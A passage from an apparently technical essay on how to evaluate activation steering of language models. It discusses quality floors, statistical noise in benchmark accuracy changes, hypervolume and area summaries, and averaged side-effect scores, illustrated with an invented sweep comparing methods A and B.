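| 1 | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

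Raj reports the share of nonzero coefficients. The share of all combinations is more useful for knowing how often steering works within a limit. With a limit of 1 point, it is less than half the share Raj reports.

The low survival at 1 point may be due more to the benchmarks than to steering, as Raj partly acknowledges. Suppose steering does no harm on average but changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions. The standard error of the accuracy change is then √(0.05/1500) ≈ 0.006, and the lower end of the interval is about one percentage point below the measured change. A harmless vector would meet the 1-point limit only about half the time on one benchmark, and about one time in eight on all three if their errors were independent, so a limit this strict needs far more questions.

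A score at a floor accounts only for the kinds of quality that the floor measures. Raj left GSM8K, a set of school math problems, out of the selection, and accuracy on it fell by an average of 10 points at the 3-point limit. The test used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations.

Scores at a fixed level of damage can help explain why one vector beats another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* approximates the relative effect of two directions as the ratio of how hard each can push within the same side-effect limit, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. The direction from a linear probe could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the difference in means, but the cosine between them was only 0.25 to 0.46, so its predicted effect is about 0.3 to 0.7 times that of the difference in means. A hypervolume wouldn't show separately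 that the probe direction did less damage per unit of push and that it was poorly aligned with the difference in means.

A study can also hold the behavior score fixed and report quality, as *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* does when it compares perplexity between methods with matching concept scores. In the invented sweep, interpolated quality at a behavior score of 0.40 is 0.90 for A and 0.80 for B. At 0.60, it is 0.60 for A and 0.675 for B, so the order reverses here too. A has no quality value at 0.80.

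### When one number is worth reporting

Areas are less noisy than single operating points because they average over several measurements. In the invented sweep, if the score at every nonzero coefficient has the same standard error σ and the errors are independent, the area over α from 0 to 1 has a standard error of about 0.45σ. Testing all coefficients on the same prompts makes the errors correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 raises the area's standard error to about 0.70σ. Reporting the best of several scores inflates the result, which an area over α avoids because it doesn't select a point.

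Hypervolume uses only the points on the measured front, so noise inflates it. Suppose two settings both have a true behavior and quality of 0.60, so the true hypervolume is 0.36. If the measured behavior and quality are 0.65 and 0.55 for one setting and 0.55 and 0.65 for the other, the measured hypervolume is 2·0.65·0.55 − 0.55² ≈ 0.41. Finding the front on the selection set and computing its hypervolume on the test set avoids most of this inflation.

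Summaries also reduce the dependence on one chosen coefficient or quality floor, but they require choosing a range to summarize over. That range can decide the ranking if the curves cross, but otherwise matters little. A hypervolume measured from the origin includes every quality level from perfect text to gibberish, and few applications can use text from the lower half.

The quality axis may already be a summary that hides serious damage. Yang and colleagues average eleven side effects, each scaled by its range. One of the strongest methods has an average side effect of 0.12 at its selected strength on Gemma-2-9B. A method that completely destroyed one ability and left the other ten intact would get a better score, 1/11 ≈ 0.09. Yang and colleagues also report the individual measures, and methods rank differently on different measures.

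For a benchmark with hundreds of concepts, the most useful single number is probably the average behavior over a stated range of floors, such as 0.8 to 1. It doesn't depend on the units of α, it gives no weight to broken text, and a user can tell whether the range fits the application. The average can also be computed from 0.5 to 1 without repeating the sweep. In the invented sweep, A leads B by 0.275 versus 0.09 over the first range and 0.43 versus 0.32 over the second, although B is well ahead at a floor of exactly 0.5. Publishing full curves is most important for concepts where the order of methods changes between the two ranges.
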